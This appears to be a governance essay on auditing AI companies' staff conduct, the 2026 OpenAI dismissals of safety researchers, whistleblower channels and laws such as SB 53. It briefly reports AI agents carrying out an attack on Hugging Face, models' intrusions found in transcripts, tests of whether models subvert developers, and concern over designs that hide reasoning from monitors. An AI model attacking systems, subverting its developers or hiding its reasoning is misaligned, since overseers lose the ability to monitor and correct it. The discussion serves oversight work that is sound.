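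Even unpaid assessors have some reason to soften their criticism, because access is valuable to them and an organisation that publishes a damaging report may not be invited back. One piece of evidence against this fear is that METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May, and Anthropic gave it the broadest access of any assessor in October. But METR is unusually well known, and dropping it might have embarrassed Anthropic. A smaller organisation could have more to lose by publishing criticism.

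Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison isn't perfect. An important difference is that banks don't choose their examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents and some areas will go unreviewed. His objection is strongest against an audit that tries to cover everything. Six people could check 150 prompt edits without much trouble if Anthropic gave them a complete list.

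### Who checks compliance

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to allowing an audit of staff conduct. METR can talk to staff fairly freely and may publish findings on the company's practices and incidents as well as on its models. It could check whether staff had followed a rule in Anthropic's policy. The published terms don't require this, and METR may reasonably decide that the models' behaviour is more urgent. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR has promised to describe the scope, access and limitations of its work in its report. Readers should therefore be able to tell what it left out.

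SecureBio is reviewing an argument about biological and chemical risks. The summer pilot at OpenAI examined the company's monitoring, which is a safeguard. An assessor can find that a safeguard works well without checking how often staff switch it off.

OpenAI's November agreements also mainly concern models and safeguards. According to thezvi, Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

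Transluce could come across departures from the rules more easily than the others because it will read OpenAI's tests, the transcripts from those tests and documents arguing that models are safe. If a document listed a test as run but no transcript existed, Transluce might notice. But its task is to judge how well the tests capture behaviour such as deception, and the agreement doesn't include a list of rules for it to check.

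OpenAI says these assessments support its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That wording could cover whether staff use the controls as written, but so far OpenAI has not announced an assessor for that question.

An assessment of a whole company may also leave staff conduct unaudited. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR used this information to assess risk, but did not check a sample of staff decisions against the companies' rules. It wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers then approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR plans to repeat this work periodically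 instead of waiting for a model's release, a schedule that would also suit an audit of conduct. Unless a law requires an audit of compliance, the internal audit department that Gomez and colleagues propose is the most direct way to get one.

### Breaches and errors that companies disclosed

Developers have disclosed some of their own failures. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found the late evaluations, which anyone with the dates could have spotted, and the weak testing techniques, which only someone who knew how a careful tester works would have noticed. This suggests that developers are more likely to miss failures like the weak techniques.

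In 2026 Anthropic found its models' intrusions by searching old transcripts, automated monitors flagged many of its faulty training environments, and Irregular alerted OpenAI to the problem in its tests. These cases may not all have broken a written rule, but in each one the company either looked for a problem it already suspected or received a warning. Auditing a random sample can reveal departures from the rules that nobody suspects.

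A company that looks harder for departures from its rules will disclose more of them, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of how well its staff behave. A developer that reports five departures in 150 sampled decisions may be better run than one that reports none and doesn't say how many decisions it checked.

Anthropic's policy requires it to report noteworthy deviations from its safeguards, but it can report only those that somebody has noticed. Its risk reports would be a convenient place to publish the results of a regular audit. For each rule, the company could state how many decisions were made in the period, how many the auditor checked, how many departed from the rule, how many had valid exceptions, and which problems from the previous report remained uncorrected.

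## Enforcing rules against staff: the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

When an audit finds that someone broke a rule, the company can give them training, withdraw their access to a system, cut their bonus or dismiss them. According to an economic model that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 essay on crime, a sanction deters someone if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection, is larger than what they gain by breaking the rule.

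Suppose an engineer would gain 1 by skipping a review and saving an afternoon, but would lose 10 if her manager found out. If managers notice one skipped review in twenty, her expected penalty is 0.5, so she skips it. In this model, noticing one in five would deter her as much as punishing her four times as harshly, because either would raise the expected penalty to 2. But Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on criminal deterrence found much better evidence that people respond to the chance of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment. If employees respond similarly, a company gains more from reliable logs than from threats of dismissal.

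### How vague rules discourage permitted conduct

The engineer in this example knows exactly what the rule forbids. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that uncertainty about what a rule forbids can make people break it more often, but can also make them avoid conduct it allows.

Suppose a researcher is helping an outside evaluator and has ten useful documents, which she can rank from least to most sensitive. Each one she shares is worth 1 to her because it improves the investigation. The company tells her she may share the first six. If she shares more, there is a 40% chance that the company will notice and dismiss her. Dismissal would be a loss of 50 to her, so her expected penalty is 20. The four forbidden documents are worth only 4 to her in total, so she stops at six.

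Now suppose the company has told her only to "use good judgment", and she thinks it is equally likely to draw the line after any document from the third to the ninth. On average the line is still at six. But handing over the fourth document carries a one-in-seven chance of crossing it, which is an expected loss of 20/7, or about 2.9, for a gain of 1. She therefore stops at three. Because of this chilling effect, as lawyers call it, the evaluator misses an average of three documents that the company would have allowed her to share.

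If the company noticed only 10% of breaches, the expected penalty would be 5. A clear line at six would still deter her, since the forbidden documents are worth only 4. But with the vague line, each extra document would add only about 0.7 to her expected penalty, so she would hand over all ten. Vague rules chill people most when the penalty is severe and they expect to be caught.

### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

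On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Mowshowitz, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, notes that OpenAI declined to name them at the time. They were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and had publicly expressed alarm about the dangers of AI.

The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They argued that developers should preserve the ability to read this reasoning because it offers clues about how the model makes decisions. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs for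 models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps.

Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, he shared a version with Greenblatt that contained no company secrets.

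Korbak, by contrast, dealt with Greenblatt because Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help it read the logs. The outside researchers spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), so they probably had to ask many questions by message. Korbak says he messaged Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time.

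On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The security officers saw that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m.

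Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. All three researchers deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

Wang's case also involved an executive's mailbox, which she had once needed to access for her work. In September she opened a sensitive email addressed to the executive. She says she did so by mistake, reported it immediately and did not share the contents. She also says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, but it did not.

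### The two accounts

OpenAI published its defence on 9 October, and ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces it in full. The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the investigation had also uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter the researchers had published the day before. OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

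OpenAI later told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang having access to the mailbox. It is unclear whether OpenAI objected to how Wang used that access or to something else.

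The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what sensitive information they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really dismissed for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing the executive's email.

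In their letter, the three said they had acted "within the working norms of the time". According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and denied being the source of The Information's story. They also wrote, in a passage that the Associated Press (2026) quotes, that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

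These accounts overlap more than the public argument suggested. OpenAI has not publicly disputed that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, and Korbak acknowledges that he used Signal. He told the Journal that OpenAI had accused him of dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels", which is a more specific reason than his first post implied. So the disagreement may be partly about how he communicated rather than whether he was allowed to. He calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. That may be true, since hackers cannot steal a deleted message, but a common practice can still break a company's rule.

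### What the public evidence leaves open

OpenAI does not appear to have published the policies that it calls clear. It could publish them without discussing any individual, and outsiders could then see whether they named approved messaging apps or left the choice to staff. The public also lacks the terms of Balesni's authorisation, the investigators' findings and any evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal. Disappearing messages may have destroyed evidence that either side would need to prove whether a chat contained a secret.

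The public evidence also doesn't show who gave The Information its story. A leaker would clearly have broken a confidentiality rule, but nothing published shows that OpenAI traced the leak to any of the three. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of being the source, though its references to a further breach of trust could lead readers to suspect something serious. A former employee would find such an unspecified accusation very hard to rebut.

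The claim of pretext could be true even if the researchers broke a rule on messaging, because OpenAI might have dismissed them mainly because it disliked their advocacy. It would help to know whether OpenAI would have dismissed an employee who did the same things but wasn't an advocate.

All three were outspoken, but this is only weak evidence of pretext. Wang had signed a petition for slower AI development, and she estimated that its signatories made up about 8–10% of staff at the leading AI companies. If one in ten OpenAI employees were similarly outspoken, and OpenAI had picked three people regardless of their views, the chance that all three were outspoken would be one in a thousand. But the investigators were interested in people who knew a particular safety researcher. If eight in ten of those people were outspoken, the chance would be about a half.

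Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and on 16 November it announced METR as one of four assessors. By then METR had hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators had reportedly suspected. After the announcement, Korbak argued that the assessors' access fell well short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised, as Boise State Public Radio reported. Through November, OpenAI does not appear to have published its evidence against the three, and they do not appear to have changed their account.

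Korbak also told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. The theory of vague rules predicts this fear, but the account is second-hand and comes from someone in dispute with the company. Mowshowitz observes that current OpenAI staff have not commented. They could be afraid, but they could also support the decision, know nothing about it or want to keep a colleague's dismissal private.

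### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In 2024, OpenAI had dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He worked on its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. He gave his version on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Mowshowitz summarises it in *OpenAI #8* and warns that it is only one side of the story.

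Aschenbrenner says he wrote an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop spies from stealing its models and research. After a major security incident, he gave the memo to the board, and HR reprimanded him for doing so. OpenAI later searched his communications and accused him of leaking information in a planning document he had shared with outside researchers about six months earlier. He says he had removed the confidential parts, and that OpenAI could point only to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027–2028, which matched his team's public mission. OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he couldn't remember whom he had sent the document to.

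He says that sharing such documents was normal at the company, and that OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason it had dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure, and that the company had dealt with the security incident and informed the board before he joined.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the company treated the same document more harshly because its author had complained to the board, and a quieter employee in his position would have kept his job. But the public has only his recollection of a private conversation and the company's denial of its substance, which don't settle the matter.

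As in the later dismissals, he removed what he considered secret, shared the rest with an outside researcher and believed that his colleagues did the same. In 2024 Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, described the unwritten policy as letting staff worry about AI in public as much as they liked, with "just one red line", which was sharing confidential information. Mowshowitz doubted that this was the only one. Even if it was, Achiam's description leaves employees to work out for themselves whether a document is still confidential after they have edited it.

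The two episodes also differ in the explanations that staff say they received. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him a detailed explanation, and it embarrassed the company when he repeated it. Mowshowitz suggests that this experience may have influenced how OpenAI handled the 2026 dismissals. That is speculation, but an employer has a reason to say less if its explanations may be repeated on a podcast.

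### Written rules on talking to evaluators

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A week later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced such a rule for its own staff. It encourages them to share information with METR, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* also reports. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (how a model is built internally). According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic said it excluded model architecture because of the high risk of a leak.

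Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that information and share their evidence and conclusions with the public. When METR asks an Anthropic employee a question, the employee should answer unless an exclusion applies, whereas an employee under a general duty of confidentiality would normally stay silent without permission.

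OpenAI took a different approach in November. Its document *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on employee discussions and attestation. Under its terms, Apollo Research relies on OpenAI's list of approved interviewees and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on it.

A list gives clear notice to the people on it. But the terms as described mainly govern what the assessor must do, and they leave unclear whether an unlisted employee breaks a rule by starting a conversation. An employee worried about a test might reasonably decide not to risk approaching an assessor. OpenAI could remove this doubt by stating that employees may always approach an assessor, even if a detailed discussion has to wait.

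The table applies a rule like Anthropic's to the acts at issue in the OpenAI dismissals.

| Act at issue | What the rule would have settled | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's discussions with METR's investigators | He could share most information relevant to risk | Whether a contractor such as Greenblatt counted as part of METR's team |
| Balesni's sharing of a proposal with Greenblatt | Very little, if Greenblatt received it as a Redwood researcher | What OpenAI's authorisation covered |
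| Use of Signal and disappearing messages | Nothing | Which apps staff could use and how long they had to keep messages |
| Wang's use of an executive's mailbox | Nothing | Who should have removed her access, and what she could open meanwhile |
| The leak to The Information | Nothing, since any confidentiality rule would forbid it | Who was responsible |

A sharing rule would therefore have helped Korbak most. He was dealing with an organisation that OpenAI had invited in, and with such a rule he would have known what he could discuss. The rule would have needed a separate clause on communication channels to settle the argument about Signal.

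The exclusion for model architecture would have caused difficulty, because the researchers were worried about the architecture itself. A design that lets a model reason without writing down its steps is both a valuable trade secret and a possible danger. Anthropic has an internal approval process for sharing architecture when a question of risk depends on it, but the employee needs to know whom to ask. A better rule would name an officer who must answer within a day, and would protect any employee who follows the answer. An officer who wrongly allowed a disclosure would be responsible for it.

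### What fair enforcement requires

Fairness and deterrence usually both require that employees have notice of a rule before they act. A sanction can influence employees only if they can tell what conduct will lead to it. In the example of the ten documents, the evaluator got twice as many documents under a clear rule as under a vague one, and none that the company wanted to withhold. Some conduct needs no special notice, since anyone at an AI company knows not to send a secret design to a reporter. But an employee who deletes messages on an app that her colleagues also use may not know that the company objects.

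Employers have to give notice when they change how they enforce a rule, as well as when they change its wording. If managers had ignored a ban on Signal for years, the ban would have become what Gouldner called mock bureaucracy, and employees would see sudden enforcement as unfair. OpenAI could still have enforced such a ban by announcing a date after which it would apply and explaining how to move existing conversations to an approved app. The public accounts are still missing some facts, including whether managers tolerated Signal.

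Consistency means treating like cases alike, whatever the employee's opinions. If a company punishes only one in fifty employees who use Signal, the others have to guess why. If that person recently criticised the chief executive, many will conclude that the criticism was the real offence, and they may stop criticising while continuing to use Signal. The company could compare each proposed dismissal with earlier cases, with names and any mention of the employees' views removed. Where there are no earlier cases, the decision-makers could write down how they would treat a well-liked employee who had done the same.

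Employees also need to be told the reasons for a dismissal. Without them, an accused employee can't point out that the investigators misread a message or overlooked an authorisation, and colleagues can't tell which conduct to avoid. After the OpenAI dismissals, a cautious colleague might have avoided Signal, METR and every outside safety researcher, although OpenAI may have objected to only one of these. Korbak and Balesni both say what they heard concerned their contact with outsiders, which OpenAI says it encourages. A written reason such as "you sent this document to this person on this date without the required approval" would have been much more informative.

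Most employees in California, where OpenAI is based, work "at will", so their employer can usually dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the actual reason isn't unlawful. The main argument for giving reasons is therefore that it is good management, although a company may have to explain a dismissal if it is later sued.

Proportion means that the penalty reflects how serious the breach was. Suppose the company with the vague line imposed a penalty of 5 for each forbidden document instead of dismissing the researcher for any breach. With a 40% chance of detection, the expected penalty for each forbidden document would be 2. She thinks the fourth document has a one-in-seven chance of being forbidden, so her expected penalty for sharing it is about 0.3. It rises to about 0.9 for the sixth and 1.1 for the seventh, so she shares six, the number the company wanted. This match depends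 on the numbers, and a penalty several times larger would make her too cautious again. But a graded penalty makes her less cautious than the threat of dismissal does, because she would no longer lose her job over a small misjudgment.

The company should also punish reported mistakes much more lightly than hidden ones. Suppose it would discover 20% of hidden mistakes. Reporting a mistake then makes punishment five times as likely, so an employee who cares only about the penalty will report it only if the penalty is less than a fifth of that for a hidden mistake. This matters in Wang's case if, as she says, she reported the email straight away. OpenAI's promise to forgive good-faith mistakes would encourage such reports, but staff who believe her account may doubt that promise.

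An appeal lets someone who did not take part in the first decision correct it. Suppose dismissal is a penalty of 50 for an employee and the company catches 30% of leakers, so a leaker's expected penalty is 15. If the company also wrongly dismisses 10% of innocent employees who talk to evaluators, their expected penalty is 5, and leaking adds only 10 to it. An appeal that cleared half of the dismissed innocent employees, and none of the leakers, would cut the penalty for talking to evaluators to 2.5 and raise the difference to 12.5. It would deter leaking more strongly, make it safer to talk to evaluators, and reduce the number of punishments.

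The person who hears the appeal should have access to the evidence and no stake in the outcome. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee might suit cases involving safety researchers, because it doesn't report to the executives who dismissed them. Transluce can take its disputes with OpenAI over access and redactions to that committee. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a similar route for employees it dismisses over contact with an assessor.

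### Secrets and private investigations

Companies have good reasons to keep parts of this process private. If OpenAI said which statement about Astra an employee had leaked, it would confirm that the statement was true. Publishing the evidence could expose colleagues who had cooperated in confidence, or reveal how the security team detects leaks. Privacy can also protect the accused, because an employer that publicises every suspicion will sometimes ruin an innocent person's reputation. OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private and doubts that a public argument would resolve anything.

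These arguments apply much more strongly to publication than to telling the employee. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the researchers with any specific concerns. A private letter would not reveal an employee's conduct to anyone who didn't already know about it, though the employee could publish the letter, just as Aschenbrenner publicly repeated the explanation he was given. The company can limit that risk by describing the breach without restating the secret, such as by identifying a document by its title and date. If even that is too sensitive, the employee could read the evidence on company premises before an appeal.

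A company that suspects a leak also has to act quickly, because someone with access to a model's design can copy it in minutes. But it can suspend that person's access the same day and decide about dismissal later. OpenAI dismissed the researchers about a week after inspecting their phones, which was probably long enough to put the allegations in writing and receive a reply. Colleagues may assume that a suspended person is guilty, but the company can reverse a suspension much more easily than a dismissal.

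Inspections of personal phones need their own limits because an investigator looking for one leak may come across medical messages, union discussions or a conversation with a journalist about something else. The company could require a written reason for each inspection and restrict it to named contacts and dates. It could also tell employees whether they may refuse and what happens if they do. It is unclear from the public accounts whether OpenAI's researchers had a real option to refuse.

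Investigators can more easily establish what happened if staff use only approved channels that keep a record. But employees who know that their employer can read every message to an evaluator will be less frank about the company's failings, which is why METR has proposed private interviews. A company could require recorded channels for documents and technical data but let staff speak to evaluators in private. The evaluator would keep its own notes, and an independent reviewer could inspect them if the company had specific evidence of a leak. Employees might still reveal secrets in conversation, but the company already accepts that risk when they have lunch with friends from a competitor. It can reduce the risk further by keeping its most sensitive designs from staff who do not need them.

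## When leaders depart from the rules: reporting channels and law

OpenAI's managers could dismiss the three researchers, but only its board could dismiss its chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board that expects this reaction is unlikely to act over something as small as a skipped approval.

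Leaders also have less need to break rules than their staff, because they can often change what the rules require. Anthropic's chief executive can propose amendments to the policy he applies, and OpenAI's chief executive can approve a release without the Safety Advisory Group. An engineer needs permission to skip a test, but a chief executive can grant the exception himself or conclude that the rules never required the test.

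When a leader departs from the rules, the people most likely to notice are subordinates whose pay and promotion the leader controls. They need a way to report it without going through that leader, and somebody outside the company may need the power to act on their reports.

### How a report moves through OpenAI

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI believes that the chief executive approved wide internal use of a model without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework requires. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company can report such a concern. She can tell her manager or the Compliance team, or use an anonymous line that OpenAI introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026).

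What happens next depends on how the company classifies her report.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Breaking the law; intentionally violating an AI safety policy | Unsafe model behaviour; noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject experts |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke the law or a policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
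| Timing | Acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days | No deadline; Compliance reports when the review is over |
| Board involvement | The Audit Committee may hear of serious allegations | The Safety and Security Committee may hear of it "as appropriate" |

The engineer's report could be classed as misconduct or as a safety concern. The chief executive may have committed misconduct if he knew that the framework required the safeguards, but if he misread it, the report is probably a safety concern. Nobody can tell which until someone investigates, so Compliance has to guess before it decides how closely to investigate. It could avoid this by treating every alleged breach of the framework as possible misconduct until it learns otherwise.

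The classification matters because OpenAI does not consider its review of a safety concern a formal investigation. Compliance may conclude that the matter is a business decision and that the appropriate people took part in it. This review suits disagreements about judgment, since a company can't investigate a colleague every time someone thinks a release is unwise, but it works badly for an alleged breach by the chief executive. The framework gives him the final decision, so reviewers will nearly always find that the right person decided, and can only ask whether he had enough information. In the framework, OpenAI promises to track and "appropriately investigate" reports of noncompliance, which seems to require more than this review.

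OpenAI's process for investigating misconduct would also be hard to apply to the chief executive. After establishing the facts, the investigator is supposed to agree on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". The chief executive reports only to the board, and OpenAI doesn't specify which director would act as the manager.

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is a preliminary assessment by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies. AIWI had sent OpenAI comments on the company's earlier, three-page policy. AIWI judged that the new policy fully or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations and was the most comprehensive published by any frontier developer. At that time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs.

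AIWI also found that the policy gave reporters no way to appeal an outcome and omitted several things that California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires. The law obliges large developers to give reporters monthly updates, remind staff of their rights every year, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must keep it from that person. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do all this in practice. But an engineer deciding whether to report the chief executive would want to know beforehand that the executive won't see the report.

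### What protects the person who reports

OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, meaning they reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as isolation. It does not include "honest feedback or performance management", and a hostile manager could describe a bad review that way. For reports of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, the company may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

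AIWI doubts that employees could enforce this ban in court beyond their existing legal protection, because most American technology companies employ staff at will. Anonymity helps, but less when the report concerns a leader. OpenAI says it can't trace reports sent through its anonymous line, but if only four people attended the meeting where the chief executive waived a safeguard, he can guess who reported it.

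The engineer can also go outside the company. OpenAI tells staff they may report to a public authority without notifying the company, and points them to the California attorney general's hotline. SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If such an employee sues over a dismissal and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

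The protection has two gaps. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill, and the engineers who could see the network settings in the misconfigured tests of 2026 worked for a contractor. The act also does not list evaluators such as METR among those who can receive protected disclosures, so it may not cover the conversations at issue in the 2026 dismissals.

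OpenAI's policy is stricter about outsiders who are not public authorities. Its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and "using non-approved communication channels". The second example is relevant to the argument over Signal, although the policy doesn't list the approved channels. In the European Union, the law may protect staff who go to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as when a company or an authority has failed to act in time on an earlier report.

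AIWI recommends that insiders consult an independent lawyer before they report anything serious. It suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research by Kohn and colleagues which found that people who report internally make up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it also depends on how many whistleblowers report internally. If 95% of whistleblowers first told their employer, and employers retaliated against everyone equally often, internal reporters would make up 95% of the cases. The advice about lawyers is still sound, because legal protection depends heavily on whom the employee tells. In 2018, for instance, the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation does not cover people who report securities violations only within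 their company.

### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic has published a procedure for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that it is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because other, unpublished policies cover violations of law and misconduct unrelated to scaling. Anthropic wrote the procedure for its employees and board members, but research partners and organisations that evaluate its models also seem able to use it, for example to report that staff skipped a required test. People can report anonymously through an outside company's software.

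Reports normally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also interprets the policy and helps make the main decisions under it. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic therefore promised a way to send reports about the officer's own conduct to one or more board members. The company also promised to protect people from retaliation for reporting and not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage them from raising safety concerns in public.

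The October 2024 text provided this route only for reports about the officer. A report that the chief executive had broken the policy would have gone to the officer, who would have had to investigate the chief executive even though the two approve risk reports together. SB 53 now fills part of this gap by requiring the company to pass reports to its directors, except anyone the reports accuse. But a quarterly summary could reach the board three months after the model came out. A report that accuses any executive should go directly to a director who doesn't work for the company, and that director should be able to hire an outside investigator.

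### How a company's policy becomes a legal duty

Until recently, a safety framework was a promise that no regulator was specifically responsible for enforcing. SB 53 changed this in California on 1 January 2026. Boies Schiller Flexner's *How GCs Can Get Ahead of California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that the law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the framework must describe how the company identifies and reduces risks, responds to serious incidents and governs itself. Large developers must follow the frameworks they write.

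The table compares SB 53 with two other laws and with the accord that six companies signed at the White House.

| Instrument | Main duty | Who it binds | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
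| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | Similar large developers | Attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
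| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Nobody with legal power | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services assessments of the risks from using their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The California Legislature exempted these assessments from the state's public records law. A state official can therefore learn about a risk that the company would not publish, but journalists and outside researchers can't check whether the official acted on it.

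California's fines are small. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly analysis. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. A California case could still hurt a company beyond the fine itself, because it would produce evidence that customers, investors and private plaintiffs could use.

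The legislature also changed the act so that companies must report some types of incident only if they actually cause harm. This may help explain why OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which its agents carried out, fell outside the act's disclosure and enforcement rules, as Politico reported and The Next Web relayed in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and by August 2026 it was asking California to make the law stricter.

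Unlike the American acts, the European code is voluntary. Signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, which applies whether or not the company signs. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission fines breaches of the act, but a signatory that ignores the code loses its simplest way of showing compliance. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both the code and SB 53, and reassesses it at least once a year. If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the framework for European purposes, it will draft a plan to correct this and update the framework "as appropriate". An update could correct a bad rule or allow the same conduct in future, so a regulator should ask for both versions.

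None of this guarantees that anyone outside the company checks its staff's conduct. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, but the pollution audits in Gujarat showed that an audit's value depends on who chooses the auditor. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers an advantage in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which might have discouraged such leniency.

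The White House accord also calls for an outside auditor, which SB 53 doesn't require. But a company that dismissed its auditor would break only a political promise. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said he would name someone to oversee it. Companies may comply as long as the president cares about it or they want government contracts. An employee who reported a breach of the accord couldn't cite a legal duty the company had violated unless the same conduct also broke a statute.

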